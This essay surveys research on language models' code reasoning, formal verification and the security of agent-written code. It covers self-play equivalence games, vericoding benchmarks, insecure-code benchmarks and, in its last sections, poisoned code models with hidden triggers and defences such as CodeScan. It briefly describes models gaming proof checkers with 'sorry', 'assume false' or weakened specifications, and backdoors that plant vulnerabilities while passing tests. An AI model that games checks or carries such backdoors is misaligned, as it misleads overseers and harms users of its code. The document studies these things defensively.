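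In the semantic inequivalence game of Miceli Barone and colleagues, one language model, the generator, receives a short Python program and writes a variant that behaves differently on at least one input. It must also supply such an input, so that every puzzle has a solution, and it loses if the two programs behave alike on that input. A second model, the evaluator, receives both programs but not the input, and wins if it finds any input on which they differ. A checker verifies the answers by running the programs, so nobody has to judge them.

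The checker treats a program that exceeds the time limit as one that runs forever. If the limit were always four seconds, the generator could write a variant that waits slightly longer and then returns the original's answer. The researchers made the limit random to discourage this. A variant that waited ten seconds would still count as different, but it would be a poor puzzle, because any input would solve it.

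Both models started as GPT-4o mini, and the original programs came from MBPP. The evaluator tried each puzzle ten times, and the puzzle's difficulty was the number of failed attempts. The researchers trained the generator mainly on puzzles that the evaluator had failed at least half the time. After seven rounds, they trained the evaluator once, on its own correct answers.

The evaluator then solved 91.67% of puzzles based on programs that neither model had trained on, up from 88.37%, which reduced its failures by a little over a quarter. On puzzles based on the training programs, its success rate rose from 75.99% to 86.98%.

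Even the untrained evaluator solved most of the puzzles, so the generator never became a strong opponent. In theory the puzzles can keep getting harder, because no evaluator can be perfect, but one round of evaluator training is little evidence of how far this can go in practice. A stronger generator might also stall the game by hiding differences behind a hash. The researchers suggest asking for slightly easier puzzles, such as those the evaluator solves 30% of the time.

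They also tested whether the game had taught the evaluator anything useful for other tasks, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano:

| Benchmark (% correct) | GPT-4o mini before | After | GPT-4.1 nano before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped function names | 1.65 | 5.35 | 2.80 | 2.50 |
| The same, reasoning step by step | 1.90 | 2.30 | 14.35 | 10.05 |
| Spotting security fixes in Python | 82.43 | 82.51 | 83.20 | 83.33 |
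| Spotting vulnerable C and C++ code | 55.23 | 55.60 | 54.76 | 55.27 |
| MBPP+ | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 82.9 | 82.3 | 84.1 | 87.2 |

In the first benchmark, a line of code swaps the meanings of two built-in functions, for example so that `len` prints and `print` measures length. The model must choose between code that accounts for the swap and normal-looking code that ignores it. These models nearly always chose the normal-looking code, so they scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, scored 94% when tested on a tenth of the questions.

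The paper describes its security gains as small but consistent. In its table they are all below one point, and with step-by-step reasoning the trained models did slightly worse than the untrained ones. The largest gain on HumanEval+ is five of its 164 problems. The paper does not compare the game with simpler ways of producing training examples, such as fixed kinds of edits, so even the real gains may not depend on having two models compete.

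### A mistake in the checker

An earlier version of the paper reported better results for GPT-4.1 nano, but its checker had a bug. The checker tested whether two results were the same object in memory, not whether they had equal values. It could therefore report a difference between two programs that both returned [1, 2], because each program created its own list. It also failed to reject inputs that were invalid for the original program. As a result, some of the "diverging" inputs in the training data were not diverging.

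After training on this data, an evaluator scored 7.40% on the swapped names, up from 2.80%. The version of the paper sent to reviewers presented this as a success. With the corrected checker, the trained evaluator scored 2.50%. Miceli Barone and colleagues report that the checker's error affected only GPT-4.1 nano's results on that benchmark. They still publish the old score but don't treat it as evidence of a useful skill, partly because the trained evaluator was worse than the untrained model at spotting security fixes.

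They argue that running the programs judges the game better than asking another model does, because the verdict stays reliable however good the players become. That is true if the checker is correct, but theirs had a bug and gave wrong verdicts on something as ordinary as a list.

### Adding proofs to the game

An evaluator trained only on programs that differ gets no practice in recognising equivalent ones. In *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification*, Poon and Miceli Barone (2026) therefore added a second task, used half the time, in which the generator had to write an equivalent variant and prove the equivalence. The evaluator now only had to say whether the two programs were equivalent.

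The programs were in Haskell, a language whose functions have no hidden state. Liquid Haskell, a tool that uses an SMT solver, checked the proofs. Without its set-up lines, one of the paper's examples looks like this:

```haskell
double  x = x + x
double' x = 2 * x

{-@ lemma :: x:Int -> { double x == double' x } @-}
lemma x = double x === double' x *** QED
```

The line in special brackets is the claim that the functions agree for every integer x. The last line is the proof. Liquid Haskell replaces each function with its definition, and the solver confirms in a single step that x + x equals 2x for every x.

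Most proofs need more than that. The paper also shows two functions that reverse a list. One reverses everything after the first item and then puts the first item at the end. The other goes through the list and puts each item at the front of a new list. To prove that they agree on lists of every length, the generator would need induction and a separate fact about what the second function does when the new list already contains items.

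The generator, a small model with 7 billion parameters, seldom produced such proofs. Over seven rounds it made 1,750 attempts at each task, and 34 equivalent pairs (1.9%) passed the checks, compared with 903 pairs that differed (51.6%). Many of the rejected variants may have been equivalent, because a correct variant still failed if its proof did. Liquid Haskell is also poorly suited to programs that may run forever or have no result for some inputs.

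To find out what the proofs contributed, the researchers trained evaluators on four different sets of pairs. They tested them on EquiBench, a benchmark in which models judge whether two programs are equivalent and random guessing scores 50%. These are the results for its Python programs:

| Training set | Equivalent pairs | Different pairs | Different algorithms | Renamed variables | Both changes |
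|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 34 | 903 | 57.4% | 69.8% | 55.9% |
| Large, differences only | 0 | 1,839 | 54.0% | 61.4% | 54.5% |
| Small, mixed | 62 | 78 | 55.5% | 63.2% | 54.7% |
| Small, differences only | 0 | 156 | 53.3% | 65.8% | 53.7% |

The main experiment scored higher than the large set of differences in all three categories with about half as many examples. Poon and Miceli Barone conclude that the equivalence proofs alone account for the model's reasoning ability. This seems too strong, because in the two small sets the equivalent pairs raised scores by one or two points in two categories but coincided with a loss of 2.6 points on renamed variables. The researchers warn that the small sets may not be representative.

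The gain may also have a simpler explanation, which is that a few examples with the answer "yes" might help whether or not anyone has proved them. The evaluator never sees the proofs, which only guarantee that the label "equivalent" is correct, and in the sets without equivalent pairs the right answer is always "no". A set with equivalent pairs that had only passed tests would have distinguished between the two explanations, but none of the four sets included such pairs.

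### Judging equivalence without a proof

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, asked 17 models whether the programs in each of 2,400 pairs were equivalent, as half of the pairs were. The best model, o3-mini, was right 78% of the time. It did much worse on pairs of GPU programs, where it recognised 90.5% of the pairs that differed but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. Another model, o1-mini, answered "different" for almost every GPU pair and recognised only 2.5% of the equivalent ones. The equivalent GPU programs did the same calculation but looked very different because their loops had been heavily reorganised.

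Similar-looking programs could also mislead a model into calling them equivalent when they were not. The researchers took an equivalent pair and deleted a line from one program that made parallel threads wait for each other. One thread could then read data before another had written it, but o3-mini still called the programs equivalent. It changed its answer when the researchers gave it a hint about the missing line.

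The benchmark labels two Python programs as equivalent if both passed a programming contest's tests, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may have missed faults. The labels for assembly programs are stronger because a tool proved that the pairs labelled equivalent are equivalent.

Those models all date from January 2025 or earlier. In *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024), most of the open models did no better than scores that compare the text of two programs. But *SCRBench* (2026) reports that the strongest models now answer its yes-or-no questions almost perfectly, while weaker models become less accurate as the number of edits between two programs grows. Models must also identify which edit changed the behaviour, because a correct yes or no does not show that a model understood each edit.

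*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, on EquiBench's Python programs and other sets. In the failures it examined, some models drew conclusions too early and others lacked relevant knowledge. Such models could still help users choose which programs to examine first. But a bare "yes" gives the user nothing to check, so it is better to ask for an input on which the programs behave differently if the answer is "different", and for a proof if the answer is "equivalent".

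### Programs that come with a proof

A computer can always check a finished proof step by step, but no general method can compute in advance how long a proof might be. For example, if a program halts, a complete record of its run proves that it does. An algorithm that could compute a maximum length for such proofs would solve the halting problem, because a computer could check whether any text up to that length is a valid proof.

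Practical tools divide the work between the proof's author and the computer. In Dafny, and in Verus, which checks Rust programs, the author states what must be true before and after a function runs. The author may also have to add hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. An SMT solver then searches for the remaining steps, and may fail even if the program is correct. In Lean, the author's commands build a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

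In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how well models could do "vericoding", which means writing a program from a formal specification and proving that the program meets it. In one task, the inputs are two binary numbers stored as lists of zeros and ones. The specification requires the program to return their sum in the same form. The model can choose any method of addition that it can prove correct.

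The researchers gave nine models more than 2,100 tasks in each language. Each model usually had five attempts per task and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Success rate | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 27% |

Unlike pass@k, the last column is useful even without hidden tests, because a user can run all nine models and keep any program whose proof passes. This works even if the models are unreliable, as long as the specification and the checker are correct.

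Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus was harder than Dafny partly because its proofs must handle machine numbers that can overflow. They attribute the low success rate in Lean mostly to training on mathematics rather than programs. In all three languages, the models wrote code easily and had more trouble with the proofs.

These rates are probably too low for current models. On the older task of adding hints to existing Dafny programs, the best rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. The rate for all the models combined was 96%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark and another that requires models to complete or repair proofs within a larger, existing Lean project.

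### Proofs of the wrong thing

A proof shows only that a program meets its formal specification, which may not match what people wanted. Bursuc and colleagues examined five randomly chosen successes for each language and task source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. When a Dafny specification was weak, the models sometimes wrote a trivial program that met it.

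One of the Lean tasks is to write functions that insert items into a heap and remove them, and to prove that removing all the items produces a sorted list. If that were the whole specification, an insert function that discarded every item would satisfy it, because an empty list is sorted. One ordinary test would expose the fault, so tests remain useful even for a program with a valid proof.

Weak specifications can also make models look better at writing proofs. The researchers kept one collection of about 4,000 Lean tasks separate because its specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial answers. At least one model succeeded on 41.8% of those tasks, compared with 27% of the other Lean tasks.

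A model can also submit an answer that passes the checker without a real proof. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and in Dafny, `assume false` makes the checker accept anything that follows. A model that is allowed to edit the specification can replace the requirement with "true". The researchers blocked these tricks and found no others in the results they inspected. They had also expected a model to comment out the specification by opening a comment in the part of its answer before it and closing the comment in the part after it, but none did.

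### Faults outside the proof

lean-zip, a compression library, is a larger example. According to Lean (2026), the language's own site, a general-purpose AI converted the widely used C library zlib to Lean, passed its test suite and proved the code correct. One of the main theorems says that for any data smaller than one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing it returns the original data. A later version replaces the fixed limit with one that the caller chooses.

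On its own, this theorem is a weak specification of a compression library. Two functions that returned their inputs unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It also does not cover the decompression of files that the library did not produce, which are the kind an attacker would supply. lean-zip has other proofs, including some about the compression format, but proofs cover only the properties that someone has stated.

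*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes a Claude agent's attack on the lean-zip library in April 2026. The theorems and documentation had been removed so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up. Sixteen fuzzers ran the library about 105 million times over 19 hours. They found no memory faults in the verified code, but two faults outside it.

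One bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs. An archive records the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking this against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes would make lean-zip run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and may write far more data than that, overwriting other parts of memory. The fault affected every version of Lean at the time, so a program could have a valid proof and still contain it.

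kirancodes.me treats the clean result for the verified code as the most remarkable finding. It is encouraging, but the proofs may deserve only part of the credit. Lean itself prevents many memory faults, even in programs with no proofs, and the fuzzers found none in the unverified archive code either, apart from the one in the runtime. The fuzzers were also looking mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they provide much less evidence about whether the compression was correct.

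The compiled program may even behave differently from the program in the proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For an enormous starting position, its logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean has an option that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so Trail of Bits could combine the two results to "prove" that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits could then prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

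The kernel was not at fault. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, and the list showed that this theorem's proof relied on the compiler, so a careful reader could have rejected it. But most people who use a verified program run its compiled version, so they rely on the compiler even if the proof does not. Lean's developers corrected the function within five days. Lean also has several independently written kernels, which reduce the risk of a false proof being accepted because of a bug in one of them. But the kernels don't check whether the compiled program matches its definition.

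### How far verification can scale

Bursuc and colleagues expect AI to make verification much less laborious. They imagine that compilers will prove programs correct as a final step and people will write only specifications. Recent progress supports the part about proofs. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic has announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Few programs are likely to need a proof that long.

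Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed for centuries about what it means. Some software also has a short specification. A sorting function has to return the same items in order, and the main requirement for a compression library is short even though the code is long. Verification should scale best to programs like these, because a person can read the whole specification and notice if something is missing.

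Most tasks in the vericoding benchmark need fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often. Bursuc and colleagues name SWE-bench as a future challenge. The proof may be the easier part of that challenge, because many SWE-bench issues are too vague about what the software should do, and somebody would have to settle that before a model could prove anything about the patches.

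A model could draft the specification too, and some benchmarks already test this ability. But if the model misreads the request, the specification and the program may contain the same mistake, and the proof will still succeed. A person has to compare the specification with what the user wanted, which could take a long time for a large application.

Someone who already has a trusted program can avoid writing a specification by proving that a new program is equivalent to it. Tools can do this for some short pieces of code. The assembly programs in EquiBench, for example, average 14 lines. A more basic problem with larger programs is that popular languages such as Python and Java have no official mathematical definition. Miceli Barone and colleagues point out that the rules of these languages exist in prose or in a standard implementation. To get a proof about existing code in such a language,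 a developer may first have to port it to a language like Lean, as the AI did with zlib, and then check whether the port still does everything users relied on.

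## Insecure code and hidden conditions in the prompt

A program can do everything requested and still let an attacker take over the server it runs on. One task in *BAXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of small web services, is to write an online calculator. A user who sends "3 + 4 - 2" should get back 5. An easy solution is to pass the text to the programming language's built-in evaluator, which does the arithmetic correctly but may also run any other code they send. Even a valid calculation, such as 10 to the power of ten billion, could keep the server too busy to answer anyone else.

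Functional tests for this calculator would consist of sums, and the dangerous version would pass them all. Security depends on how the calculator handles every input anyone could send, including text that isn't a sum.

### Working programs that fail security tests

Security benchmarks run both functional tests and security tests on each program. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features of Python projects that human programmers had first written insecurely and later fixed. ("Vibe coding" means telling an agent what the software should do and accepting its code with little or no review.) The agent receives the project without the feature and has to write it from a description that doesn't mention the vulnerability. For every task, the original insecure version passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, while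 the corrected version passes both.

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet passed the functional tests on the most tasks, 57.0%, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. One of these was a password check for Django. Checking a password takes noticeable time, and Django deliberately spends about as long on a login that cannot succeed. The agent's version returned immediately if an account had no usable password. Its answers were all correct, but an attacker could tell from the quick reply that the username existed.

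The problem is older than coding agents. In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (2024), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that almost half of the short programs it obtained from five models had bugs, many of them potentially exploitable. The center found the bugs with a bounded checker and used prompts chosen because they tend to produce insecure code. In BAXBENCH, from early 2025, the best model wrote working programs for about 60% of the tasks. The highest score any model achieved was 35% when programs also had to withstand the benchmark's attacks.

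Endor Labs, which sells security tools, now runs newer agents on SusVibes tasks. Its *Agent Security League* reported that an early leader in functionality scored lower on security than Claude 4 Sonnet had. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives much better results from September. The newest large benchmark, LSCBench, is built from 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*).

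| Agent and model | Tasks from | Tested by | Functional | Functional and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | SusVibes | Zhao and colleagues | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | SusVibes | Endor Labs | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | SusVibes | Compagna | 73.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | SusVibes | Compagna | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | LSCBench | Wu and colleagues | 89.1% | 24.7% |

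The rows are only roughly comparable. Compagna excludes tasks whose security tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess, and removes solutions that a model seems to have copied or memorised. Removing these solutions changes the order at the top. With them included, Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 on security by 46.4% to 41.3%. A language model decides which suspicious solutions count as cheating, so the exact figures depend partly on its judgement.

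Fable 5.1 was the only model to solve a task from html-sanitizer, a library that removes dangerous code from text before a website displays it. The library also converts unusual characters to standard ones, such as the wide angle brackets used in East Asian typing to ordinary ones. The insecure version converted characters after it had removed dangerous code. An attacker could therefore write a script with wide brackets, which the library would pass as harmless text and then convert into a working script. The secure version converts the characters first. A tester who entered only ordinary web pages would see no difference between the two versions.

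### Security rules that nobody wrote down

LSCBench has three tasks for each vulnerability: filling in a function, writing a whole file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, and passed both the functional and security tests on 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score, but it wrote secure code in all three tasks for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities. Some of the researchers belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model helped write the tests and finished in the middle of the six.

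One task was to restore a Java service that imports settings from an archive of files in YAML, a common text format. Kimi K3 wrote a version, ran 33 checks of its own and fixed a fault with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The YAML library's default mode lets a file specify which types of object the program creates, which can be dangerous if an attacker supplies the file. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed every test.

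The results varied greatly by type of weakness. Across the six agents, 34.3% of attempts on memory-safety tasks were functional and secure, compared with 0.7% on tasks where the program might reveal private information. Wu and colleagues explain that a memory check is local to the code being written, and careful programmers include it anyway. Deciding which data to withhold requires a policy, which the task descriptions never state.

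Some of these failures are therefore partly failures of the specification. Nobody wants a calculator that runs a stranger's code, so an agent should prevent that without being asked. It is less obvious who may see a field in a customer record, so an agent may have to guess. In such cases, the hidden security tests resemble the SWE-bench tests that required behaviour the issue did not mention. An agent could still ask the user, or choose the more restrictive option and say so.

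Both benchmarks consist of features that people had already got wrong, and Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large codebases, so the low scores don't mean that three quarters of all agent-written programs are insecure. An agent writing a simple program, such as a unit converter, has fewer opportunities to write insecure code.

The scores can also be too high, because a security test tries only particular attacks and a program that withstands them may fall to another. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used a system to write new attacks for the BAXBENCH tasks, and more programs failed these than had failed the experts' attacks. The researchers checked all 71 new security tests by hand and found only one unsound. They warn that attacks meant to exhaust a server's resources are often unfair in both the new set and the experts' set, because the task descriptions do not say how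 much data a program must handle.

### How a few words or nearby code change the result

Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents with one extra sentence that asked for secure code without plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained 15.6 and 16.9 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1. The functional scores hardly changed.

Zhao and colleagues had much less success with Claude 4 Sonnet. Telling it exactly which kind of weakness to avoid raised its combined score from 11.8% to 15.1% and slightly lowered its functional score. But their ordinary prompt already included a general security reminder, so the two experiments measured different changes. At least for the newer models, an evaluator who includes such a reminder may greatly overestimate how secure the code will be for users who leave it out.

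Existing code in the project can matter even more. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. The two tasks in a pair were identical, but similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure in one version and mostly insecure in the other. For example, the existing code might check the length of data before copying it in one version but not in the other. Five models attempted each task five times.

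GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of its attempts when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. Across models, the drop averaged 35.4 percentage points and was never smaller than 25. An attempt counted as secure if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original fault did not crash it. Some of these attempts may have been wrong in other ways, and 20 tasks from five projects are a small sample, but the drop is too large and consistent across models to dismiss.

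In a second experiment, the agents wrote new web services next to finished ones that they did not need to read. The average gap between results with secure neighbours and results with insecure ones was only 7.8 points. Neighbours with faults that could not occur in the new service made little difference, which suggests that the agents copied particular patterns rather than becoming careless in general. Telling the agents to follow the existing style widened the gap. Warning them not to copy bugs reduced the harm from insecure neighbours for some models, but also reduced the benefit of secure ones.

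When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the vulnerability 69.9% of the time. This suggests that the agents often had the information needed to avoid the fault but did not use it while writing. A separate review request could catch many of these faults with little extra work, though it would miss nearly a third.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

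In November 2025, the security software company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could write insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China, even if they had no obvious connection with the code. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of added words, some of them politically sensitive, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Without the added words, 19% of the programs had vulnerabilities. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did.

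Each set of added words produced 250 programs, so 27.2% means 68 were vulnerable, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the baseline rate. Chance alone would rarely cause such a gap for a set chosen in advance. But a striking result picked from 121 is likely to be exaggerated by chance, so the real effect may be smaller.

CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code for certain groups. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content might have given these words negative associations, which affected its code as a side effect. That is possible, but there are simpler explanations. The added words also describe what the software is for, and public code for industrial control systems may be less secure than other code. The model may also have learned from fewer or poorer examples connected with some places. Comparing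 code for the same control system in Tibet and in an uncontroversial region of similar size would help separate these explanations from the political one.

CrowdStrike benefits commercially from concern about insecure code, so an independent replication would be especially valuable. Sun and colleagues' study used different models and no political words, so it is not a replication. It does confirm that context can strongly affect security, but the context that mattered in their study contained code the agent could copy, and a mention of Tibet does not.

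Whatever the cause, an evaluator using only ordinary prompts would have found the 19% rate and seen no sign of the higher one. CrowdStrike found the difference because it suspected that political words might have an effect and tested them.

### Scanning a model for planted vulnerabilities

Researchers call a model poisoned if an attacker has tampered with its training data to make it write insecure code. Some poisoned models write insecure code whenever they receive a suitable task. Others do so only when the prompt contains a trigger, so they look normal in tests on ordinary prompts. The attacker can choose a trigger that an evaluator is unlikely to try.

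*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, which looks for the insecure code without needing to find the trigger. CodeScan relies on an observation from BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models. A poisoned model given an ordinary prompt followed by the first token of the attacker's chosen output tends to write the rest of that output, even without the trigger.

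The evaluator has to name the kinds of vulnerability to look for, and supply a few harmless prompts for each. A prompt might be an unfinished function that is about to display a web page, because an attacker could want the model to use an unsafe method there. CodeScan then does the following:

1. It adds one token to the end of every prompt and collects the model's continuations.
2. It converts each continuation into a syntax tree, which records the structure of the code, and removes superficial differences such as the names of variables and files.
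3. It looks for a structure that recurs across the different prompts.
4. It asks a language model whether that structure contains the vulnerability in question. If so, it reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise it tries the next token.

The second and fourth steps correct the main weaknesses of BAIT on code. BAIT looks for continuations that repeat the same tokens, so it can miss an insecure pattern that appears with a different file name each time. It also raises false alarms because harmless code is often repetitive. For example, almost any model will continue a list of months the same way. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the right first token, it recovered the attacker's code from only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

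CodeScan needs only the model's outputs and a list of tokens, which can come from a different model. However, a full scan with 50,000 tokens and ten prompts would require 500,000 continuations for each kind of vulnerability. Yan and colleagues report that CodeScan still ran 5.5 times as fast as the most effective earlier method they tried.

The CodeScan paper reports an accuracy of over 97% in tests on 117 models, with four kinds of attack and three kinds of vulnerability. CodeScan's F1 score, which falls if a scanner misses poisoned models or wrongly flags clean ones, was about 0.98 out of 1. The paper also reports substantially fewer false alarms than earlier methods. But the test seems to have included at most 33 clean models, because at least 84 were poisoned. Even if CodeScan had flagged none of 33 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

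The false-alarm rate matters a lot if poisoned models are rare. Suppose a company scans 1,000 models, ten of which are poisoned, and the scanner flags all ten but also flags 2% of the clean ones. It would raise about 30 alarms, and about 20 of them would be false.

A scanner may also correctly detect insecure code but wrongly attribute it to poisoning. CodeScan treats a recurring vulnerability as evidence of poisoning, which makes sense if a clean model would normally write secure code for the same prompt. The LSCBench results suggest that this is not always so, because some weaknesses appeared in code from nearly every model, even though nobody had tampered with the models. A user would still want to know about such a weakness, but it would not justify accusing the model's maker of sabotage.

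CodeScan can miss vulnerabilities that are not on the evaluator's list, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that it finds new or unusual kinds. It also relies on poisoned models completing the insecure code even without the trigger. Models tended to do this in experiments, but may not do so for every attack. The largest models Yan and colleagues mention have 34 billion parameters and complete unfinished code. It is unclear how well the method would work on a much larger agent that reads a project, runs tests and revises its work.

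Improving the scanner cannot close every gap. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient black-box test can distinguish some backdoored models from clean ones.

### Hardware designs that pass every check

The theorem is about detecting an altered model, so it does not rule out weakening a trigger without knowing whether one exists. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) try this with models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Engineers check a Verilog design with a testbench, a program that simulates the design on test inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones.

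A poisoned model can add something harmful to a chip design without changing any output that the testbench examines, so the design passes every check. Yang and colleagues found that poisoning a model left its score on ordinary benchmark tasks about the same or raised it, so the poisoning would not show up as a drop in score. The consequences can be worse than in software, because nobody can patch a chip once it is made.

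Their defence assumes that attackers usually hide triggers in wording that does not affect what the chip should do, such as requests about style or quality. A trigger in the functional requirements would be riskier for the attacker, since changing those requirements could make the design fail its testbench. Such a trigger might also rarely appear in users' prompts. The researchers note that the known attacks they reviewed all follow this pattern.

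A small language model first reduces the user's request to its functional requirements. For example, it would remove "efficient" from a request for an efficient 4-bit shift register with asynchronous reset. The researchers trained the model on 9,600 examples, based on 100 that two Verilog engineers wrote by hand.

The code generator then works from both versions of the request. A language model writes one token at a time by assigning a probability to each possible next token. If the full and reduced requests give similar probabilities, the defence changes the output little. If the probabilities differ greatly, the extra wording must be having a strong effect, so the defence gives more weight to the reduced request. Yang and colleagues found that always deleting the extra wording, though simpler, made the designs worse, because harmless remarks about style often provide useful context.

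The defence was tested against three attacks on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. It reduced the attacks' success rate from an average of 89% to 2.16% on one benchmark and 1.39% on another. The share of correct designs stayed about the same or rose by up to 8.9 percentage points.

The method needs the probabilities of possible next tokens and some control over how the model chooses among them, but it does not need the training data or the trigger. It is therefore not purely black-box, and a customer of a service that returns only finished code could not use it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could place a trigger in the functional requirements, which would need a different defence.

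Treating requests about quality as suspicious may prevent them from improving the code. The defence classes a request for a secure design as non-functional, since it does not change what a testbench checks. In LSCBench, a sentence asking for secure code nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score. If such a request had a similar effect on a Verilog model, it would also change the probabilities of the next tokens, and the defence might suppress the improvement along with the attack. A testbench would not reveal the loss, because the designs with and without the improvement would both pass.
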